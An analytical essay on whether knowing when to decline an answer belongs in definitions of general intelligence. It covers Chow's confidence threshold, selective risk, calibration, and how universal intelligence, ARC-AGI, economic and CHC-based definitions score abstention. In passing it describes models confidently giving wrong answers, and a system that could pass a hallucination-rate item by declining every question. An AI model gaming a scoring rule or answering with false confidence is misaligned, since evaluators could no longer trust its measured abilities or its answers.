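# Should Knowing When Not to Answer Count Toward Definitions of General Intelligence?

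## What it means to know when not to answer

Abstention, in artificial intelligence, means declining to answer a question because the answer would probably be wrong or because no answer exists. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, faces this choice with every question. If asked "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?", the model can state an author's name as fact, offer a name as a guess, or reply that it knows of no such novel. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) pairs this question with "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" The questions differ only in the title, but *Starlight Reverie* comes from a collection of made-up things, so any author's name is wrong. A system that names Jane Austen for the real novel and declines the other question has done better than one that names an author for both,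 but people disagree about which ability this shows.

One view is that a system shows more intelligence when it declines to answer a question it would have to guess at. If it cannot tell its knowledge from its guesses, a definition of general intelligence should count that against it. Consistent with this view, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists metacognition, the knowledge of one's own cognitive processes and the ability to monitor and control them, as a faculty. But declining may show only caution. Caution is a tendency, and a cautious system and a reckless one may know exactly the same things. Declining may also reflect how the test is scored, since a system can sensibly guess under one scoring rule and decline under another.

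Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work instead of in one specialty such as chess. There is no agreement on a more exact definition. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term has no precise meaning, and quote OpenAI's charter, which speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several competing definitions, including one that counts human professions and one that borrows ten domains from a psychological theory of human cognition. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to the use of different definitions. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived,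 and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted. That same month, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions years ago but by others still lacks essential faculties. More evidence about what systems can do may not settle the matter. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, both sides largely agreed on what the model did and disagreed on whether it counted, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Abstention could easily raise the same problem, because researchers can measure how well a system declines to answer and still have to decide whether that ability belongs in the definition.

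### Declining and refusing

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to what they know. In one prompt, Itai and colleagues ask for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door. A model that refuses could very likely write the tutorial. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, use the term safety refusal for cases where a model declines a harmful or disallowed request even when it could comply. A model abstains, by contrast, when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer.

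Other writers use one term for both. *Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and gives it three sources: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. This grouping suits someone building a chatbot, who has to handle all three, but it is a poor one for judging intelligence. If a model refuses a thousand requests about picking locks, it has followed a policy, and its refusals don't show whether it can tell what it knows.

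Saying "I don't know" is only the plainest way to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they should not answer directly, also counts expressions of high uncertainty and replies that point out a fault in the question. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts requests for clarification, warnings about conflicting data and halted workflows. An agent also abstains if it finishes the sound parts of a job but blocks the faulty part. Explaining why going ahead would be unsafe counts too, so abstention by agents is not clearly separate from safety refusal. Hedged answers are difficult to score. Wen and colleagues class "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention, and anyone who scores a test has to decide how much credit to give such a reply.

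### Three grounds for abstaining

A system can have three reasons to abstain. It may lack knowledge that others have, because it never learned the answer or cannot recall it reliably. The question may have no answer, as when someone asks who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. Or a task may have an unmet precondition, meaning that something it requires is missing or false. For example, an agent asked to send a customer a signed contract may find no signed contract in the folder, or may not have permission to send email.

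Missing knowledge is a limit of the system, and another system with a better memory would have no reason to decline, whereas the empty folder is a fact about the world. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) builds on this difference. It separates whether the available information and environment warrant completing the task as specified from the agent's own probability of succeeding. Any agent, however capable, should stop when the contract is missing. Noticing the gap takes attention and some checking, but arguably no self-knowledge.

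The reasons for not answering are easier to separate in theory than in a test. Itai and colleagues classify their question about an invented novel as beyond the model's knowledge, though nobody could answer it. The model may have little basis for distinguishing an invented novel from a real one missing from its training data, because it has no information about either. Another of their questions asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out. More than one film has that title, so unless the user specifies "the 2006 film", the useful reply is to ask which one they mean. A system spots that ambiguity by knowing about films, so a benchmark full of such questions would measure general knowledge and careful reading more than self-knowledge.

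Wen and colleagues use separate scores in their formal account, one for how far anyone can answer the query and one for the model's confidence in its response. If either score is zero, the model abstains fully. They also observe that answerability is hard to express as confidence, which makes sense because a model can be very confident that a question has no answer.

### The parts of a good abstention

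Whatever its reason for not answering, a system can abstain well only if it has the option to decline, has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and weighs that estimate against the consequences of a wrong answer.

Many systems have no way to decline to answer. An ordinary machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, returns a category for every input, including those unlike any in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes this as both the key function of such models and their drawback. Benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer have nearly the same effect, because a system can give that reply but never scores higher by doing so.

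Hendrickx and colleagues describe a classifier that can decline to answer as having a predictor, which produces answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to give them. The rejector can be a separate filter that screens inputs before they reach the predictor, or it can depend on the predictor, typically through a confidence score. A single model can also do both jobs by treating rejection as one more possible output. Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons to reject an input. One is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relation between inputs and answers, sometimes no matter how much data it has. The other is novelty, where the input is too dissimilar to the training examples.

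The choice of design matters to the dispute about intelligence. If someone adds a separate filter to a predictor, the combined system gets better at declining, but the predictor itself gains no new ability. One could say that the whole system has become more intelligent, but it would be odd to say so of the predictor. A language model that writes "I don't know" with the same machinery that writes its answers is closest to the single-model design. Hendrickx and colleagues note that in this design, the effects of the part that predicts and the part that abstains can't be distinguished inside the model. So nobody can simply isolate the part of a language model that abstains and ask whether it deserves credit. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour or from careful probing of its internal states.

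Psychologists have long distinguished monitoring, which is estimating how good an answer is, from control, which is deciding whether to give it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and warns that the evidence for monitoring and control is not equally strong. A model may have information about the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports this in large reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but still failed to abstain when it was not.

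A model that correctly abstains may understand what information is missing, or it may only be following a learned response pattern. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the second view, and adds that models often struggle to carry abstention over from one domain to another. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found researchers split on whether the skill transfers. One group argued that it does not depend on the task, and another found that training for it generalised badly across domains and models. People also learn when to say "I don't know", so the fact that a model learned to abstain proves little by itself. Transfer is the better test, because a model that has only learned which phrasings call for a refusal will make mistakes when the phrasing changes, while one that draws on an estimate of its own reliability should still abstain correctly.

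### When an answer pays

Comparing the estimate with the stakes is the part with an exact solution, which C. K. Chow worked out in papers of 1957 and 1970 for pattern-recognition systems where the underlying probabilities are fully known.

Let a right answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose *L* points, the error penalty. A system with probability *p* of being right can expect this from answering:

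*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Declining brings 0, so answering pays when *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0. Gathering the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, and therefore

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t*

*t* is the confidence threshold. With no penalty, *t* is 0, and any guess that has a chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of 1, *t* is 0.5; with a penalty of 3, it is 0.75; and with a penalty of 9, it is 0.9. If a question has no answer, every direct answer has *p* = 0, so the system should decline whenever the penalty *L* is above zero.

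Textbook versions of Chow's rule look different because they count penalties instead of points. If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and *c* for a rejection, the system should answer when *p* is above 1 − *c*. Setting *c* = 1/(1 + *L*) turns this into the formula above. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know whether *p* is above the threshold, not its exact value. With *c* = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so the system should answer whether the true chance is 0.88 or 0.96.

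Abstaining can also do harm, for instance when a patient goes away without advice. Hendrickx and colleagues account for this by assigning separate losses to a correct prediction (*C<sub>c</sub>*), a rejection (*C<sub>r</sub>*) and a misprediction (*C<sub>e</sub>*). By the same reasoning as before, the threshold is then (*C<sub>e</sub>* − *C<sub>r</sub>*)/(*C<sub>e</sub>* − *C<sub>c</sub>*). If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, deducting half a point for abstaining lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.625.

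The rule leaves the penalty, *L*, to be set from outside the system by an examiner, a user or a court. If *L* is 0, a system that follows the rule perfectly answers every question, so an examiner who sees only its answers cannot distinguish it from a system that cannot recognize its own limits.

### Coverage, selective risk and a worked example

Researchers can also describe a system's choices without fixing a penalty. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, treat a system as a pair of functions: *f* produces answers, and *g* gives, for each input, the probability that the system answers at all. Coverage is the average value of *g*, in effect the share of questions that the system answers. Risk is the average loss on the questions it accepts:

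E[*ℓ*(*f*(*X*), *Y*) · *g*(*X*)] / E[*g*(*X*)]

Here *X* is the input and *Y* the true answer. This quantity is usually called selective risk. When the loss *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it is the share of answered questions that the system gets wrong. A system that can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong can lower this risk by declining them, which reduces its coverage. A system that declines every question also makes no errors, a case El-Yaniv and Wiener set aside as trivial, so a low error rate alone is not evidence of good abstention. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes one sensible requirement, which is to maximize coverage while keeping selective risk under a chosen limit.

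Suppose a system is given 100 questions. Its chance of being right is 0.9 on 50 of them, 0.5 on 30 and 0.1 on 20. If it answers them all, it will get 45 + 15 + 2 = 62 right and 38 wrong on average. If it skips the 20 it is least likely to get right, it will average 60 right and 20 wrong. If it answers only the 50 it is most likely to get right, it will average 45 right and 5 wrong.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, *L* = 0 | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 3 |
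|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 62 | 38 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| Answer 80 | 60 | 20 | 80% | 25% | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Answer 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 10% | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| Answer none | 0 | 0 | 0% | none to measure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, answering all 100 questions beats answering 80 by two points, because the system guesses two of the 20 hopeless questions correctly. At *L* = 1, guessing on those 20 lowers its score by 16 points. Answering 80 and answering 50 tie at that penalty, because the other 30 questions have even chances and the threshold is exactly 0.5. At *L* = 3, only the strong questions are worth answering, and a system that attempts all 100 scores far below one that answers none. Answering 80 is the single best policy for penalties between 1/9 and 1. At *L* = 0.5, for example, answering 100, 80 and 50 questions scores 43, 50 and 42.5 respectively.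 Above *L* = 9, the best policy is to answer no questions.

The system has the same knowledge in every row of the table but acts on different amounts of it. An observer who sees it answer 50 questions out of 100 cannot tell whether it is too cautious without knowing *L*. A limit on selective risk works in a similar way. If the limit is 25%, the system can answer 80 questions, and if it is 10%, it can answer 50. If the limit is 5%, it can answer none, since it gets even its strongest questions wrong one time in ten. Only more knowledge, not better abstention, would let it answer any questions under that limit.

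### Calibration is not enough

The worked example assumes that the system's probabilities are right. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it states 0.9 confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, it is calibrated at that level. If it gets only 30 right, its confidence is too high by 0.3, and under Chow's threshold it will give answers that it should have withheld.

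The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes over a set of answers. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. A stated probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total before averaging if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Over the 100 questions, a system that states its true chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has an expected Brier score of 0.138.

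Suppose another system gives the same answers to the same questions but always states a confidence of 0.62. It is perfectly calibrated, because it gets 62 out of 100 right, but its confidence can't help it choose which questions to decline. At *L* = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so it answers everything and scores 24, where 40 was possible. At *L* = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so it declines everything and scores 0, where 30 was possible. If it had to drop 20 questions, it could only pick them at random, and it would still get 38% of the rest wrong on average. Its Brier score of 0.236 does reflect this weakness, because the Brier score also depends on how well a system distinguishes answers that are likely to be right from those that are less likely to be.

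A system can also have the reverse fault. Suppose it states 0.99 on the strong questions, 0.9 on the even-chance ones and 0.8 on the hopeless ones. Its average confidence is 0.925 while its accuracy is still 62%, so it is badly overconfident, and at *L* = 3 it answers everything and scores −52. But its confidence levels put the questions in the right order, so an engineer can get the full 30 points by raising its cut-off to 0.95. No cut-off will do that for the system that always states 0.62, yet the Brier score rates that system better, at 0.236 against 0.288 for the overconfident one.

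## Definitions that judge a system only by its results

Some definitions of general intelligence are based only on what a system achieves. They do not include knowing when not to answer as a separate criterion, so abstaining counts only when it improves the result. Whether it does depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which most of these definitions leave to whoever writes the test.

### Universal intelligence

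The most sweeping definition of this kind comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared definitions that psychologists had given and settled on the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them, such as a game or an exam. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's intelligence is then

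Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> · *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

The agent is *π*, and *μ* is one environment. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with an 11-bit description has a weight of 1/2,048. The sum therefore includes every environment in *E* but gives simple ones much more weight. No program can compute *K* in general, so Legg and Hutter offer a definition and not a test.

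They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which treats the formula as a single score for decision-making, rejects that justification. The dispute affects abstention because the weights determine how much each way of penalizing errors counts.

The formula has no term for declining to answer. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, wins $1 for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one, and cannot pass. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. A player who always guesses one because they know the odds will do as well as a player who always guesses one because they like the number.

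### A small environment

Suppose an environment consists of one question, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for no answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* if it answers and 0.5 if it declines, so declining is better whenever *p* is below 0.5. If *p* is 0.1, declining raises the agent's expected reward from 0.1 to 0.5 and its universal intelligence by 0.4 times the environment's weight.

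If abstaining earned a reward of 0 instead, it would no longer have an advantage. Answering would still have an expected reward of *p*, so abstaining would lower the agent's expected score unless *p* were 0, in which case it would make no difference.

Legg and Hutter's rewards cannot go below 0, so an environment cannot subtract points for a wrong answer. Rewarding the agent for declining to answer has the same effect. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*, then adding *L* to each score and dividing by 1 + *L* gives 1, *L*/(1 + *L*) and 0. The reward for declining therefore equals the confidence threshold *t*. A reward of 1/2 for declining corresponds to an error penalty of 1, and a reward of 3/4 corresponds to a penalty of 3.

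The 100-question example from the previous section fits this framework if the environment divides every reward by 100. If the agent answers everything, its expected total is 0.62, regardless of the reward for skipping. If it skips the 20 questions where it has only a 10% chance of being right, its expected total is 0.70 when each skipped question earns half a point and 0.60 when skipping earns nothing. The agent has to skip the right questions, because skipping 20 at random would give an expected total of only 0.596, even with half a point for each.

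Universal intelligence includes both versions of this exam. A fixed habit of skipping hopeless questions gains 0.08 in the version that gives credit for silence and loses 0.02 in the other, so it raises the agent's score if the two versions have equal weights. But "1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else" is a shorter rule than one with separate credit for silence, so it may well have a shorter program and a larger weight. If the extra credit takes two more bits to describe, the version that includes it has a quarter of the other's weight, and the gain and loss cancel. If it takes three, the habit makes the agent less intelligent by this measure. An agent that learns from its rewards whether silence earns credit, and acts accordingly, does better in either case, apart from any reward it loses while learning. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore credits an agent for judging when to decline,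 but a fixed habit of declining may raise or lower its score.

### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI rules

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and ties intelligence to the range of tasks that matter to people. Chollet also separates intelligence from skill. A developer can buy skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a high score proves little by itself. What counts is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

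intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected (generalization difficulty / (priors + experience))]

Value is how important the evaluator considers the task, and skill is the system's average score on it. Generalization difficulty is how much the test requires beyond the simplest solution that worked in training. Priors are the part of the solution the system started with, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning.

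In Chollet's scheme, abstention can count only through skill. Each task has its own scoring function, which rates how appropriate a response is, but the scheme doesn't specify a rating for silence. If the 100-question exam is one of the tasks, and a system must average at least 0.65 points a question to "solve" it, the credit for silence can decide who passes. When silence earns half a point, a system that skips the hopeless questions passes with 0.70 and one that answers everything fails with 0.62, but when silence earns nothing, both fail.

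Because priors and experience are in the denominator, a system that learns which questions to skip from a few rounds of feedback scores higher than one that needs thousands. If engineers built the habit in, it counts as a prior and the system scores lower, so the separate filter that Hendrickx and colleagues describe would add little to a system's score. Chollet mentions "risk efficiency" as a possible addition to the definition, but this concerns danger during learning, as when an animal explores unfamiliar ground. It does not penalize wrong answers afterwards.

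Chollet published the definition together with a benchmark, ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids and what they turn into, and the test-taker must work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. The original rules allowed three trials for each new grid, with no deduction for a failed one, so the solver Chollet sketched submits its three best candidates. Chollet also admitted that scoring each puzzle 0 or 1 was too crude, and suggested letting test-takers request more examples and scoring them by how much feedback they needed.

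The later rules still don't penalize wrong guesses. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmarks, set out its 2026 rules in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. A system submits exactly two outputs for each test grid and scores 1 if either matches the solution and 0 otherwise. If its best candidate has a 0.3 chance of being right and its runner-up 0.2, its expected score is 0.5 if it submits both and 0.3 if it holds back the runner-up. Even a candidate with a one in a hundred chance is worth submitting because it raises the expected score. In the foundation's own tests, models also receive the puzzle and return an answer grid, according to the ARC Prize testing policy.

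The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) comes closer to penalizing mistakes, because wasted actions can lower the score. It replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the system must work out both the controls and the goal. The designers count risk, data, time and computing power as resources that an intelligent system should save, and measure them all by the number of actions taken. To score a completed level, the human action count is divided by the system's and the result is squared, up to a cap. In ARC Prize's example, a system that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level.

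In ARC-AGI-3, that penalty applies only to levels the system completes. An unfinished level scores 0, whether the system made many mistakes or took no actions. The foundation ends a run at five times the median human action count, and a system that finishes just before the cut-off still gets about 4%, so a system can never gain by giving up. Stopping also keeps it from reaching the later levels, which carry more weight. In a five-level game, a system that stops after level three can score at most 40%.

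### Economic value

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company has not always treated this as a sharp threshold. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* groups the charter with two similar standards. Surveys of experts use the point when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and some forecasters use the point when AI could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025.

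How such definitions treat errors would depend on what they mean by "outperform". Suppose an insurer has 100 claims to settle. A right decision earns it $10, a wrong one costs it $30, and passing a claim to a specialist costs nothing. A clerk decides 60 claims, gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and passes on the other 40, earning the insurer $400. An AI system decides all 100, gets 62 right and 38 wrong, and loses the insurer $520. The system outperforms the clerk if the insurer counts right decisions, but does far worse if it counts money. If the same system decided only the 50 claims it was most confident about and got 45 right and 5 wrong, it would earn the insurer $300 without any added knowledge.

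The charter does not specify which count applies. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, it leaves open the boundaries of occupations and the quality, supervision, cost and time of the work. Of these, supervision matters most for abstention. If a supervisor checks every decision and catches all 38 errors, the errors only take up the supervisor's time, and the system gains little by declining. The words "highly autonomous" even count against declining, because a system that hands half its claims to people does less of the job on its own.

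The same paper raises a more basic objection, that economic value is not a cognitive property. If a court doubled the compensation for wrongly decided claims, the AI system would fall further behind the clerk even though its mind and knowledge had not changed. An economic definition can reward good abstention at realistic prices, but the result depends on those prices as well as on the system's ability.

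### Would separate credit count abstention twice?

People who judge systems by results have a strong case against scoring abstention separately. If a test is broad enough, a system that declines well will already score better on it, and a separate item would reward the same behaviour twice. Legg and Hutter do not discuss abstention, but they reason this way about other abilities. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and reasoning, and see no need to list them, since an agent without one of them would do worse in some environments. They also say that if understanding affects performance, their measure already includes it.

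Their argument against including limited resources in the definition of intelligence is even more relevant to abstention. They write that if such limits are a fact of life, the addition is superfluous, and if they are not, it is wrong. One can raise the same dilemma about credit for abstention. If declining to answer improves results, a measure of results already counts it, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see why it should earn credit.

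Double counting can rank a system above one with better results, as the 100-question exam shows. Suppose declining to answer earns half a point, and a definition gives 90% of its credit for the exam result and 10% for the share of hopeless questions declined. The careful system's score rises from 0.70 to 0.73. A better-informed system that answers every question and gets 75 right has a better exam result, 0.75, but its score falls to 0.675 because it declines no hopeless questions.

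The reply is that a separate item for abstention counts it twice only if the rest of the exam already gives credit for it. If the rest of the exam gives none, the careful system scores 0.60 and loses to an equally knowledgeable system that scores 0.62 by guessing. Adding an abstention item worth 10% of the total corrects the ranking, 0.64 to 0.558, and counts abstention only once.

Someone who judges by results can answer that the exam should simply charge for errors. That is the better repair if there is a right price to charge, but a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose do not cost the same. A fairer exam would vary the payment for silence and let the system know what it is. The table gives expected results at three payments, for systems with identical knowledge:

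| Policy | Silence pays 0 | Silence pays 0.5 | Silence pays 0.75 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Answer 80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.683 |
| Answer 50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.658 |
| Answer none | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.417 |
| Adjust to the payment | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.715 |

The system that adjusts scores higher on average than any system with a fixed habit, and the system that always abstains scores lowest. A test of this kind needs no separate item for knowing when not to answer, so the double-counting argument is sound here, but it does not support the tests described above. Universal intelligence includes every such reward but weights them by simplicity, not by how often they occur in life. ARC-AGI-2 does not penalize a wrong grid, and many factual benchmarks also score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know."

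### What the definitions leave undeclared

A definition could avoid the problem by stating how heavily it penalizes errors. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts definitions of AGI into five families and checks whether each one specifies a test, a breadth of tasks, a position on autonomy, a standard of comparison and a stable procedure. It also considers who sets and revises the definition. The paper's list doesn't include the penalty for errors, but several of the gaps it finds would make that penalty hard to determine.

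Performance definitions require a system to beat people at cognitive tasks but do not fix the tasks, the people or the rule for combining scores. Anyone claiming success can therefore choose tests that do not penalize wrong guesses. Definitions that rank systems by level describe suitable benchmarks but do not supply them. Psychometric definitions fix the abilities in advance but leave their weights to the tester, and one of them gives avoiding false recall four points in a hundred. Economic definitions have the gaps in quality and supervision already described. Definitions in Chollet's family do not specify whether a system must set its own goals or only respond to prompts, and a system given a prompt that demands an answer cannot decide whether to attempt the task. A sixth position rejects any single definition of AGI, so it has no threshold to which a penalty for wrong answers could apply.

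The paper applies its scheme to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, that claim could be established only under the performance family. Even within that family, the verdict can depend on how much credit a blank answer earns. Suppose the insurance clerk and the AI system sit an exam with the same results as before: 55 right, 5 wrong and 40 blank for the clerk, 62 right and 38 wrong for the system. The system wins by 0.62 to 0.55 if blanks earn no credit, but the clerk wins by 0.75 to 0.62 if each blank earns half a point.

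## A psychometric definition that gives avoiding false recall four points in a hundred

A definition can also list the abilities that make up general intelligence and give each a share of the total score, so abstention earns credit if it is on the list. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. It defines an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it gives 4 of 100 possible points for not making up facts.

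### Ten domains

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which guides the design of most major intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory over decades using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow abilities such as memory span at the bottom.

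Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
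| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In people, reasoning tests predict performance on other cognitive tests well. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this may not hold for AI, so they weight all domains equally.

### The test for false recall

The definition places avoiding false recall in the domain of long-term memory retrieval. Six of that domain's 10 points are for fluency, with one point for each of six kinds. Fluency tasks include listing uses for a pencil or words that rhyme with "tone" in 60 seconds. The other 4 points are for "retrieval precision", which means recalling facts accurately without inventing any. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 4 for fluency and 0 for precision.

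Some of the sample questions contain a false assumption. One asks what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the answer provided is that he never fought one. Another asks about a famous line from Winston Churchill's 1961 inaugural address, which he never gave. A different sample question asks for Hendrycks's birthday and tells the model to give the date "if you know", so it can decline.

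To pass, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on a different set of questions, OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 short factual questions, with web search and other tools switched off. The appendix cites no human result for this threshold, though it does for several others, and it offers no partial credit. Other 4-point items, such as speech recognition, are split into smaller parts, so this is the largest single step in the score. SimpleQA's questions have answers, so a pass shows how a system handles gaps in its knowledge but is little evidence of whether it would notice that Napoleon's campaign never happened.

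### Can a system pass by abstaining?

The answer depends on what "hallucination rate" means, which the appendix does not define. It could be the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, in which case saying "I don't know" keeps the rate down as much as a right answer does. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott seem to use the term this way in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), where they write that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of questions. On 4,000 questions, that is more than 1,200 wrong answers, while the pass mark allows fewer than 200.

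The rate could also be the selective risk, the share of attempted questions that the system gets wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations* describes SimpleQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but describes the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated.

The same system can pass on one reading and fail on the other. If the 100-question system from the earlier sections answers only its 50 strongest questions, it gets 5 wrong on average. On the first reading, that is 5% of all questions, which just misses the pass mark, and the system can expect to pass if it declines one more. On the second reading, it is 10% of the 50 it answered. Declining more of those questions will not help, because the system has the same 90% chance of getting each one right.

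A system that declines every question has a rate of zero on the first reading, so it would earn all 4 points. It would earn none for fluency, and its total for the retrieval domain would be 4, the same as GPT-5's. A human grader could still refuse the points, and Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a benchmark threshold as necessary but not sufficient. Khoja and Hiscott also write that a good score takes both accurate retrieval and the ability to recognise uncertainty, but the written pass mark doesn't require any right answers.

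Another item in the definition, "set recall", shows how to prevent a system from passing by giving no answers. The system sees 10 to 20 words and has to name them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. At least 90% of the words it names must come from the list, and it must name at least 90% of the list, so it fails if it invents too many words or says nothing. A 90% minimum for right answers would be very demanding on SimpleQA, but even a low one would stop a silent system from passing.

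Khoja and Hiscott report that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less than GPT-5 and came close to human rates. The Claude models of the time did not answer more questions correctly, so the difference probably reflects more frequent abstention. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) includes Google DeepMind's results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 29.3% right, GPT-5.1 got 34.9% and Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1%. To keep wrong answers below 5% of all questions with those accuracies, Gemini would have to decline about 23 questions in 100 and Claude about 66. Both would then earn the same 4 points, though Gemini would answer more than twice as many questions correctly.

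### Other items that involve noticing a gap

A few other items require a system to notice when information is missing. In reading comprehension, it must tell when a text does not settle a question. The point for long documents also requires a hallucination rate below 1% on a test built with HHEM, a tool from the company Vectara that flags claims a source text does not support. In a test on long videos, the tester shows the first *Star Wars* film and asks for Darth Vader's midichlorian count according to Ben Kenobi. The right reply is that the film does not discuss it. In a test of long-term storage, the system sees several faces with names and later must name each face it is shown or say that the face is new.

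The image tests come less close. In one, the system sees an aeroplane without its right wing and has to say what is missing. The system knows from the question that something is missing. An agent with an unmet precondition, such as a missing contract, gets no such hint and has to discover the gap itself. The *Star Wars* question is a better model for this because it is phrased as if a number were given in the film.

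These items are worth one or two points each, except the image test, which covers one of five skills that share four points. They also test vision, reading and memory, so nobody can say how many points depend on noticing gaps. None of them gives a system a task with a needed file or permission missing.

### What four points change

Full marks for retrieval precision would have raised GPT-5's score from 57 to 61 and GPT-4's from 27 to 31. Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for these two models on the definition's website. Later models answer more factual questions correctly, but that does not guarantee the 4 points for retrieval precision. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, a news report, says that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, led on tests of knowledge but was also more likely to confidently give wrong output.

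Under the strict definition, a system needs all 100 points to be an AGI, so one that fails this item is not an AGI, whether the item is worth 4 points or 40. The same is true of a system that fails to move a mouse pointer quickly, which is worth one point.

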